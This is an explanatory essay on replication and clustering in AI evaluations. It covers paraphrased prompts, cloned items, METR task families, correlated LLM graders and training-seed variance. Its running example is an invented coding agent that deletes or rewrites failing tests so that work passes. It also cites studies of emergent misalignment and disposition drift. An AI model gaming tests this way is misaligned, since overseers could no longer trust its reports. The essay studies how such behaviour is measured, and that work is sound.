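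That projection rests on the doubtful assumption that the instruments are a random sample of ways to measure the same preference. The forced choice and the prediction of that choice had a correlation of 0.99, so they hardly count as two instruments. The forced choice had a correlation of 0.01 with one of the cost-based instruments and −0.29 with the other. Averaging 38 instruments would help if each is a very noisy measure of one underlying preference, but they may measure different things, and then it isn't clear what the average would mean. Hung also used only one wording of each instrument, so the 87.6% doesn't estimate the effect of paraphrasing.

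Gringras raises a similar problem for agents, where a scaffold supplies the system prompt, tools and control loop around the model. Gringras tested six models directly and in three scaffolds on four safety benchmarks, producing 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold splits a task into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and then combines the answers. It lowered the measured safety score by 7.3 points overall. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually left out the answer options, so most of the separate calls were in effect open-ended questions. The scaffold therefore changed the test as well as the model's setting.

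Gringras then asked whether differences between models in overall safety would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The generalisability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is wide because the calculation had only five models, four configurations (including direct use) and four benchmarks. The tens of thousands of answers made the estimate for each combination precise but didn't increase the number of models, configurations or benchmarks.

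The reliability coefficient of 0.25 reflects differences across benchmarks as well as scaffolds. The largest source of variance, at 59%, was that models ranked differently on different benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, and a model can be truthful and still refuse too many harmless requests. The low coefficient may therefore partly mean that "overall safety" isn't a single trait. The estimate is also fragile, since leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58.

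### Counting questions instead of prompts

Nadaf (2026) shows how to report paraphrases and repeated answers in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of why training a model on bad advice in a narrow area can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf treats each distinct question, its paraphrases, and all answers to any of them as one unit, and reports how much this reduces the counts.

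| Part of the study | Judged answers | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|
| First step of training | 5,200 | 8 |
| Attempts to prevent or induce misalignment | 2,100 | 83 |
| Effect of training on more subjects | 670 | 52 |

The choice of unit changes both the estimate and its uncertainty. In the second part, the untreated model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time when each question had equal weight, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Giving each answer equal weight would have produced 23.0%, because eight of the questions had far more answers than the rest. Treating those 2,100 answers as independent would then have given a margin of only 1.8 points, too narrow for the interval to include 27.7%.

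In the third part, the study kept only the overall rates, so Nadaf could not resample whole questions. He instead calculated the interval as if there were only 52 answers. For a rate of 26.9%, this gives an interval of 17% to 40%, compared with about 24% to 30% if all 670 answers were used.

Even 83 questions may be a slight overcount. Nadaf added eight standard questions to a set of 75, but had started building that set from the same eight, so some questions may be counted twice. For one analysis, which used 195 rows from 75 questions, Nadaf withdraws the claim that any effect must be small, because it would not clearly hold with questions as the unit.

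Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the same principle. To test whether further training makes a model less aligned, Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, had a language model paraphrase each question six times following a checklist, and reviewed the paraphrases before use. For each trait, the analysis compares two versions of a model on the same 180 prompts, then resamples the 30 questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

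Paraphrases make a result less dependent on one phrasing, but the number of questions sets the precision. Halving the smallest change the test can reliably detect takes four times as many questions. For the self-interest trait, 30 questions were enough to detect a change of about 3 points in a model that almost always gave the aligned answer. For models with more variable answers, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points, and Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change in them would take 50 to 140 questions.

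## Are cloned, templated or grouped items replicates?

Test builders also make items that differ in content but share an origin, whereas paraphrases differ only in wording. The invented laboratory could write 25 versions of each of its 40 coding scenarios, changing the company, program and failing test each time, and run every version once. It would then have 1,000 distinct items, but the 25 versions of each scenario would form a cluster, just as 25 runs of the same scenario do.

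As with paraphrases, the 25 versions are replicates for a claim about scenario 7 with its details changed, but the laboratory still has only 40 replicates for a claim about similar scenarios.

### How items come to resemble each other

| Related items | What they share | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions about one text | The text the model has to understand | Passage |
| One question in several languages | The problem and its answer | Original question |
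| One template with new names or numbers | The steps of the solution | Template |
| Software tasks from one project | The code and its conventions | Repository |
| Tasks built around one theme | The skill, and often the setting | Task family |
| Near-duplicates | Almost everything | Set of duplicates |
| Items that a language model wrote from one example | The example's situation | Seed example |

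Small groups can sit inside larger ones. Suppose a language model writes ten templates from one seed story, and a program fills each template with 50 sets of names and numbers. A fresh test of a broad claim would start from new seed stories, so the seed is the cluster. Clustering by template would miss whatever the ten templates have in common. The tester should cluster by the widest group that a fresh test would replace. (Items from one model also share its habits, as paraphrases do.)

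A group label doesn't always mark a cluster, though. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with each of the 14 subjects sampled in proportion to its size. The paper treats subjects as clusters. By the rule from Abadie and colleagues, clustering by subject is right for a claim about academic subjects in general but unnecessary for a claim about only those 14.

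### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences for items that come in groups. Let n be the number of questions, s_ic the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ the overall average. SE is the ordinary standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. Then

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

For each cluster, the triple sum takes every pair of different questions and multiplies their scores' differences from the average. Two scores on the same side of the average give a positive product, which widens the error bar, and two on opposite sides give a negative product, which narrows it. When scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. The sum excludes pairs from different clusters because the formula assumes that clusters are independent.

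Suppose a test has three passages with two questions each. A model gets both questions right on two passages and both wrong on the third, so it scores 67%. The ordinary standard error is 21 percentage points, and the clustered standard error is 29.

To compare two models on the same questions, the tester uses the difference between their scores on each question instead of a single model's score. In Miller's invented example, two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Without clustering, his figures imply a standard error of about 1.0 point for the difference, so the gap of 2.7 points looks significant. Clustering the translations of each problem raises the standard error to 1.7 points, so the gap is no longer significant.

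### How much the correction changes

Miller also computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three real tests. Two of them, DROP and RACE-H, are reading tests with several questions per passage. Squaring the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error gives the design effect, which can be used to calculate an effective sample size and a rough intraclass correlation.

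| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio | Design effect | Effective sample size | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,890 | 0.09 |

For MGSM, 1.88² is 3.53, and 2,500 divided by 3.53 is about 710. Each problem appears in ten languages, so ρ is (3.53 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 0.28. The ρ values for the two reading tests use the average number of questions per passage, so they are too high if some passages have many more questions than others.

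Measured by effective sample size, DROP supports a less precise claim about new passages than RACE-H does, even though it has nearly three times as many questions. RACE-H barely changes because it has only 3.3 questions per passage, against 16.4 for DROP, and because answers about the same passage agree hardly more than answers about different ones. These two reasons matter about equally, since giving RACE-H either DROP's cluster size or DROP's ρ, while leaving the other unchanged, would produce a ratio of about 1.5. Perhaps a model that understands nearly every passage loses points on tricky questions rather than on difficult passages, but the ratios alone can't show that.

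The MGSM correction accounts for the variation from drawing new problems in the same ten languages. For a claim about languages in general, the sample size is ten, and clustering by problem doesn't account for which languages were chosen, just as it wouldn't account for the effect of a shared template.

### What clones can show

Clones are good evidence of how well a model handles problems from their shared template. If a model solves all 50 versions of one maths problem, each with new names and numbers, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 6% of such versions. Fifty runs of the original could not support that claim, because the model might have memorised the answer.

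Clones can therefore help detect memorisation. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark from Apple researchers, made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a widely published set of school maths problems, and filled in each template 50 times. The models it tested generally scored lower on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. Putnam-AXIOM did something similar in 2025 with university competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the originals, and its accuracy fell by 19.6 points on versions with new variables and constants.

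In a comparison of 100 original questions with 5,000 clones, the template is the replicate. The tester should subtract the average score on each template's clones from the score on its original, then analyse the 100 differences. If a model scores 95% on the originals and 90% on the clones, and the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the drop is 2.5 points. The 5-point drop is therefore only just significant.

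A real drop in scores may have a cause other than memorisation. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a badly written template can produce problems that make no sense. One check is to clone problems that nobody has published. If scores fall as much on those clones, memorisation doesn't explain the drop.

### When one repository supplies half the tasks

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks that Wang used, draws on only 12 Python projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 231 of the tasks, and the next largest project supplies 75. Three projects have fewer than ten tasks each.

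For clusters of unequal size, the design effect is approximately 1 + (m̃ − 1)ρ, where m̃ is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of tasks. This equals the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen task belongs to. Here m̃ is 129, although the average project has 42 tasks. For a claim about Python projects in general, the 500 tasks would be equivalent to about 219 independent ones if ρ were as low as 0.01, and to 67 if it were 0.05. These values of ρ are assumptions, and the true value may differ between agents. In the worst case, as ρ approaches 1, the effective sample size falls to 3.9, even though there are 12 projects.

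None of this affects a claim about tasks from these 12 projects in these proportions, but nearly half of that score measures how well an agent repairs Django code.

### Too few clusters

The clustered formula isn't a reliable correction for SWE-bench Verified, because it tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few clusters. It measures each score's distance from the sample average, which is calculated from those same few clusters, so the scores lie closer to that average than to the true one. In the example with three passages, the formula gives a standard error of 29 points, compared with 33 when it is calculated from the three passage averages.

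The extreme case is a test with one cluster, such as 1,000 clones of a single template clustered by template. The scores' distances from their average add up to zero, so the positive and negative products almost cancel, and the formula gives a standard error close to zero. The result looks almost perfectly precise even though the tester has no information about other templates.

Didenko and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that calls for about 50 clusters, because tests with a 5% threshold produce too many false positives with fewer. They put the rate at 8% to 12% for studies that treat 11 to 20 models as the clusters. Even with equal clusters whose averages follow a bell curve, the formula and the usual cut-off of 1.96 give about 6% false positives with 50 clusters, 9% with 12 and 15% with five.

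When clusters are similar in size, a t test on the cluster averages removes most of this error. The t test uses a higher cut-off for small samples (2.20 for 12 clusters). Unequal clusters make the error worse, and even 50 clusters may be too few if one of them supplies half the items.

### How METR resamples task families

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built clustering into its best-known measurement. That measurement, an agent's 50% time horizon, is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on software tasks, or estimates how long they would need. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve of success against task length.

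METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, as it explains in a March analysis of its modelling choices (METR, 2026). A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the total weight of a family with one task, instead of the 16 times it would have if all tasks were weighted equally.

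Nguyen and Fithian point out that the weights determine what the analysis estimates. Weighting tasks equally estimates performance on a randomly chosen task, while weighting families equally estimates performance on a task from a randomly chosen family. METR's square-root weighting is a compromise between the two. It seems reasonable, though it is harder to say which population of tasks the result describes.

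METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each repetition randomly draws families from the suite with replacement, then redraws the tasks within each chosen family and the attempts within each task. It then recalculates the weights and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the spread of the resulting horizons gives the 95% interval.

The family level matters because a new suite would contain new families. Resampling only the attempts would leave out most of the uncertainty, since attempts at the same task often have the same outcome. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

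The intervals are wide. The release note for the suite, METR (2026), compares it with an earlier one of 170 tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon on the earlier suite, minutes (95% interval) | 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
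| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

METR's new suite narrowed the interval relative to the estimate most for Opus 4.5, the strongest of these models. The suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, and those tasks determine where a strong model's curve falls. The relative width of the interval hardly changed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon is about an hour.

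Stronger models soon reached the limits of the new suite too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has 79 families, but few of its tasks are long enough to challenge such a model, so the relevant number of clusters is much smaller. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

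In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A small group of related tasks can have a large effect on a model's estimated time horizon. In its March analysis, METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks, so METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the influence of a few tasks rather than memorisation.

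The bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty in what it resamples, so it treats the human time for each task as known, even though METR had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. An error shared by all the human times would have a larger effect. If it were as large as the typical spread between people, it would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

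METR's intervals are also unsuitable for some comparisons. When METR moved to new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. The intervals, 4.2 to 18.1 and 2.8 to 12.4, overlap heavily, but they include the uncertainty from choosing a different set of tasks, and here the tasks were the same. METR therefore compared scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Similarly, when two models' intervals overlap, the published intervals don't show how precisely METR has measured the difference between the models, because it resamples separately for each one.

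Claims about high reliability need many more independent tasks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. This is consistent with a simple calculation in which 300 independent successes without a failure put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Three hundred clones of ten tasks would not be enough, because they could all leave out the kind of task on which the agent fails.

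### Finding clusters that nobody labelled

Sometimes no label shows which items belong together. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found non-random correlations between models' scores on different prompts, and accounting for them changed model rankings on major benchmarks. Similarity in meaning between prompts explained some of the correlation, as did failures that many language models share. Two items can therefore belong together because models fail them in the same way, even if their topics differ.

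A tester with scores from many models can first check whether the items in a suspected group have similar average scores. If they do, the group shares a level of difficulty, which widens the error bar on any one model's score. The tester can then subtract each item's average and each model's average from the scores and check whether the remainders are correlated between items in the group. If they are, some models do unusually well on the whole group and others unusually badly. This widens the error bar on the difference between two models, while shared difficulty has little effect on that error bar.

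Testing every pair of items for correlation will turn up many false clusters. With 20 models, the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard deviation of about 0.23. A benchmark of 500 items has 124,750 pairs, so more than 6,000 of them would pass a test at the 5% threshold even if no clusters existed. It is safer to identify suspected groups in advance, for instance by searching for similar text, and then compare the average correlation within them to the average within random groups of the same size. Related models are a further complication, because five versions of one model do not provide five independent observations of how two items correlate.

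Testers can also check for independence by measuring how well a curve predicts unseen tasks, even with only one model. When METR runs this kind of test, it leaves out a whole task family at a time, because similar tasks could reveal information about each other. A tester can compare the results with those from leaving out single tasks. If predictions improve when other tasks from the same family stay in the data, those tasks are not independent evidence.

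Nguyen and Fithian made a similar comparison for repeated runs of the same task. A model that assumed runs were independent, given the agent and the task's length, predicted that about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so the outcomes of runs on the same task are much more alike than the agent and the task's length can explain.

These checks can also miss real clusters. Mandujano Reyes simulated weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores, and a standard statistical model fitted to them estimated the variance between clusters as zero. So a check that finds no correlation is not enough reason to treat items from the same passage, template or repository as independent.

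## Do several graders give independent readings?

One language model graded all 1,000 attempts in the invented evaluation. Suppose this grader detects when the agent deletes a failing test, but not when the agent rewrites the test so that any program would pass. It will mark every attempt with such a rewrite as honest, and grading another 1,000 attempts would not correct this error.

Some of a grader's errors are random and average out over many answers. Others come from misreading a particular scenario and average out over many scenarios. The grader's offset, the average amount by which it scores too high or too low, is the same throughout the evaluation, so adding answers or scenarios doesn't reduce it.

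Suppose again that average scores vary between equally competent graders with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The laboratory clusters correctly by scenario but ignores the variation between graders. The table shows how often its 95% interval would contain the average score from all such graders.

| Scenarios, with 25 runs each | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error (points) | ±8.5 | ±2.7 | ±0.9 |
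| Intervals that contain the average over graders | 80% | 40% | 13% |

The laboratory's answers share a grader just as the four tanks in Hurlbert's example share a water supply.

One grader can be enough for comparing two models. Hurlbert points out that a chance event, such as a change in the weather, does no harm if it affects every unit in every treatment. Likewise, if one grader is equally lenient to both models, the leniency cancels out of the difference between their scores. It still raises each model's own score, and the difference is biased if the grader favours one model.

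### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing proposes a framework called total evaluation error, which splits a score into effects of the item, the wording, the temperature and the grader, plus interactions between pairs of these. An item-by-grader interaction, for example, means that graders disagree about particular answers by more than differences in their overall leniency would explain.

Messing treats items and wordings as random, because evaluators usually want their claims to cover items and wordings beyond the ones they tested. Messing treats temperature as fixed, like the dose of a drug. The grader is also fixed, because evaluators choose one deliberately and rarely want to generalise to a population of graders.

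Messing applies the framework to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three model graders judged whether 141 responses from four models were safe. In the table, each source's contribution to the variance of the average is its variance divided by the number in the second column.

| Source of variance | Divided by the number of | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Graders | 43.8% |
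| Item, within a hazard category | Items | 20.8% |
| Item-by-grader interaction | Items × graders | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-grader interaction | Wordings × graders | 12.4% |
| Repeated calls to a grader | Items × wordings × temperatures × graders × calls | Under 0.5% |

The three grader terms add up to 73%. Adding items would not reduce the grader or wording-by-grader terms, so even unlimited items would cut the standard error by at most a quarter. Having the same grader score the same response again would barely reduce it.

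Three graders are too few to estimate a variance precisely, but the result does not depend on any one of them. When Messing left out each grader in turn, the share due to the grader terms stayed between 68% and 83%. The 141 responses also answer only 36 requests, so they amount to fewer than 141 independent items for a claim about new requests.

In this demonstration and another on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected margins were about two to three times as wide. Messing also used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With one grader and one wording, 95% intervals had reasonable coverage for 100 comparisons but contained the target only 78% of the time for 2,000.

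The target in that test was the average over three graders and five wordings, not the human votes. Messing's corrected interval also allows for new graders, even though the framework treats the grader as fixed. The interval is therefore too wide for a claim about one fixed panel, and in simulations with a fixed panel it contained the target 99% to 100% of the time.

### How far apart graders are

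Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models grade their own and one another's answers. One of their tests was MT-Bench, which has 80 conversational questions, with answers scored from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score each grader gave to two of the models.

| Model tested | Qwen as grader | Llama as grader | GPT as grader | Gemini as grader | Claude as grader |
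|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Qwen's score was 5.99 ± 0.23 with Claude as the grader and 8.39 ± 0.16 with Llama. Each margin reflects only the uncertainty from using 80 questions with one grader. With one answer per question and one grader, differences between graders made up more than 94% of the variance of a model's score. Even unlimited questions would therefore narrow a margin that included those differences by only about 3%. Grader differences made up a smaller share of the variance in Messing's safety test, partly because Messing averaged over three graders.

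The offsets don't cancel when models are compared, either. Qwen came last in the panel's average but tied for first when it graded itself, and three different models came first depending on the grader. A tester also can't measure a grader's offset once and reuse it. Gemini was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of simulated mental health conversations.

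Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the graders. The tester shuffles the questions and assigns the five graders in turn, so each scores a fifth of the answers. The graders' average offsets cancel, and the tester needs no more calls than with one grader. With five calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of repetitions with a single randomly chosen grader, compared with 20% with rotation.

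Shuffling matters because if the questions are listed by topic, each grader could get a different topic. Hurlbert warns of a similar risk with regularly spaced plots, because their spacing may match a repeating pattern in the field.

Rotation recovers the average of these five graders, which is also the study's standard for success. If all five are too lenient towards a certain kind of answer, the average will be too.

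### A grader that always agrees with itself

Having a grader score the same answers twice doesn't show whether its scores are right, because a grader that marks every attempt as honest would agree with itself perfectly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Louis Zhu, 2026) reports a pilot with 20 responses in which a model grader gave identical scores both times. Its reliability coefficient was therefore 1.000, and would have been however good or bad the grader was.

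A common alternative, internal consistency, measures how well the parts of a checklist agree. In the main study, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers for ten points each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The grader was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts, almost always because it credited a point that the answer didn't make. Its verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for the correct verdicts.

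The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed in quality. In simulations with the same rate of grading errors, changing only the spread in answer quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Baihan Lin, 2026) reports a similar problem with real interviews. The study combined 11 models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 raters, which scored 189 people for depression. The raters' median internal consistency was 0.91, but a rater's consistency had a correlation of only 0.02 with how well it identified people whose questionnaire answers suggested depression.

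Other forms of consistency were more informative. Agreement across rewordings of the instructions correlated with accuracy at 0.71, and agreement between random runs at 0.76. So a grader that often contradicts itself is probably a poor one, though consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### How many graders is a panel worth?

Using several graders reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The earlier formula for effective sample size also gives the number of independent graders a panel is equivalent to, with ρ as the average correlation between two graders' errors.

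Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on choosing the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the same correlation for a panel that checks labels on products in online shops.

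| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of graders |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.39 between graders, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent graders. When all nine of Kohli's graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent graders would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason first increased it.

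Some correlation is inevitable because hard items mislead everyone. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same tests. The estimate is rough and treats the annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that people share fewer errors than these models do.

Treating each grader's vote as a replicate is pseudoreplication. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and had ten graders vote on each pair, giving 1,000 votes per draw. They tested whether the graders significantly preferred the responses that the benchmark marks as better. In one category of questions, the result was significant in 79% of draws when the test counted every vote, and in 52% when it counted each pair once. In two other categories, including maths, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

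The effective number describes how much the panel's average error varies, and it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. For a published average over many items, the direction of the shared errors also matters. Shared errors largely cancel when the graders wrongly pass as many answers as they wrongly fail, but not when they all miss the same kind of cheating.

### Do graders from different companies help?

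Models from different companies may learn from much of the same text, so they aren't necessarily independent graders. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, pairs with the same developer or underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for these shared features.

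Studies differ on how much more correlated graders' errors are when the graders share a model family. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, about 0.44 against 0.39, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. The gaps may differ partly because the *SynthAVE* panel varied the prompts as well as the models.

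Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between two graders' errors depended more on the models' capability than on which company made them. On one benchmark, the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. The frontier graders made few errors, so these correlations are imprecise.

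The cause is unclear, but accurate graders may err mainly on answers that are hard for every frontier model. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation on that benchmark, but the study measured difficulty with the small open models, which may find different answers hard.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A more independent panel can also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, the effective number of graders doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok, which was equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders.

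These comparisons are possible only because the benchmark has reference answers. Without human judgements or known answers, a tester can measure how much graders disagree but can't tell which of them is right or whether they are all wrong. Messing's framework has the same limit because it measures how reliable scores are, not whether they are correct.

Kim and colleagues show that using a model's own answers as the answer key can bias scores. Scores were too high for models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because the grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Scores were too low for stronger models because the grader rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. This matters for frontier evaluations, where the tested model may be better than any available grader. The bias may be smaller when a grader can check a solution without having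 to find it.

A few labelled cases can improve graders' agreement and accuracy. In Lin's depression study, two randomly chosen raters that each ranked people reasonably well still disagreed about 40% of participants. Resetting each rater's threshold using questionnaire results from 40 participants halved the disagreement and raised average accuracy from 61% to 75%.

Corrections estimated on one set of cases don't always work on another. When Lin subtracted each rater's average error on the first interviews from its scores on a new set, the raters typically flagged 23% of the new participants, although 34% met the threshold on the questionnaire. The labelled cases used to estimate a correction should therefore come from the evaluation itself.

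The attempts that people read should also cover many items, because a grader's errors cluster on particular items. In Zhu's data, three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors. If the invented laboratory can have people read only 200 attempts, it should choose five from each of the 40 scenarios rather than all 25 from eight scenarios.

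## What is the replicate when the claim is about a training method or about models in general?

Suppose the invented laboratory develops a training method to make its coding agent more honest. It trains one model with the method and one without, then runs each 25 times on the same 40 scenarios. The treated model is honest in 80% of runs and the untreated one in 70%. The standard error of the difference, clustered by scenario, is 2.5 points, so the gap is four standard errors. That is good evidence that these two models differ. But the method is applied to a training run, so the training run is the replicate for a claim about the method, and the laboratory has only one with the method and one without.

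The missing quantity is how much two models would differ if the laboratory had trained both in the same way. Let σ_s² be the variance in the true score between models that differ only in their training seed, and suppose the laboratory trains R models with each method. The variance of the difference between the methods is

2σ_s²/R + SE²

where SE is the standard error due to scenarios and runs. More prompts shrink only SE. If σ_s is 5 points, the gap between two identically trained models has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A method that does nothing would then appear to have a significant effect in about half of such experiments. If the laboratory added enough scenarios to bring SE down to 1 point, that would happen in 78% of them. Hurlbert's beetle counts went wrong in the same way.

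With one model per method, the laboratory has to take its estimate of σ_s from other experiments that repeat the training.

### How much identically trained models differ

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. In one test, the models had to identify which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was about the same for every run, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points.

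Gender bias on the same test varied far more. It was measured as the correlation between a model's pronoun choices for each occupation and the real share of men and women in that job, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. A researcher who tested only one copy of BERT could have reported either almost no bias or a lot.

Sellam and colleagues then tried treating the bias with further training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The treated models' correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so comparing one treated model with one untreated model could have made the treatment look harmful. Because they treated a copy of each of the 25 models, they could compare each model with its treated copy. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

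They also asked whether it helps to use the swapped text from the very start of training. For this they trained 25 new models, whose average correlation was 0.19. They tested the difference with a bootstrap that can resample the training seeds, the occupations, or both.

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

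The top row supports a claim about these 60 occupations, and a claim about occupations in general should use the bottom row. Even 25 trained models per method could not make up for having only 60 occupations.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did something similar for Pythia, an openly published family of text-generating models. They added 45 training runs to five existing ones, which gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, or weights. Average accuracy was again mostly stable across seeds, but the individual answers were not. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models with different seeds agreed at only about 0.5. Two models can have the same score and still fail on different questions.

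Training also became unstable in two of the ten runs at the largest size, and their final accuracy was clearly below that of the other eight. If one run in five fails like this, a comparison of two methods with one run each has a 32% chance of including exactly one failed run. The failure rate is uncertain, since two failures in ten runs are compatible with rates from 6% to 51%.

Gender bias also varied a lot between these models, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the bias tests are unreliable and that the models may not differ so much. The same caution applies to the BERT result, because with only 60 occupations, some of the spread may reflect how each model happened to handle those jobs. All of these models are also tiny by current standards, so their spread is at best a rough guide to a frontier model's.

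### Repeating the fine-tuning or the pretraining

Training usually has a long first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and a much shorter one, fine-tuning, which adjusts its behaviour. Researchers who repeat the training often repeat only the fine-tuning. With P pretrained models and F fine-tuned versions of each, the variance of the average score due to training is

σ_p²/P + σ_f²/(PF)

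where σ_p² is the variance between pretrained models and σ_f² the variance between fine-tunings of the same one. Ten fine-tunings of one base model shrink the second term, but P is still 1. They can show that a fine-tuning method reliably changes that base model. Whether it would change other base models in the same way is a separate claim, and for that claim the ten are one cluster.

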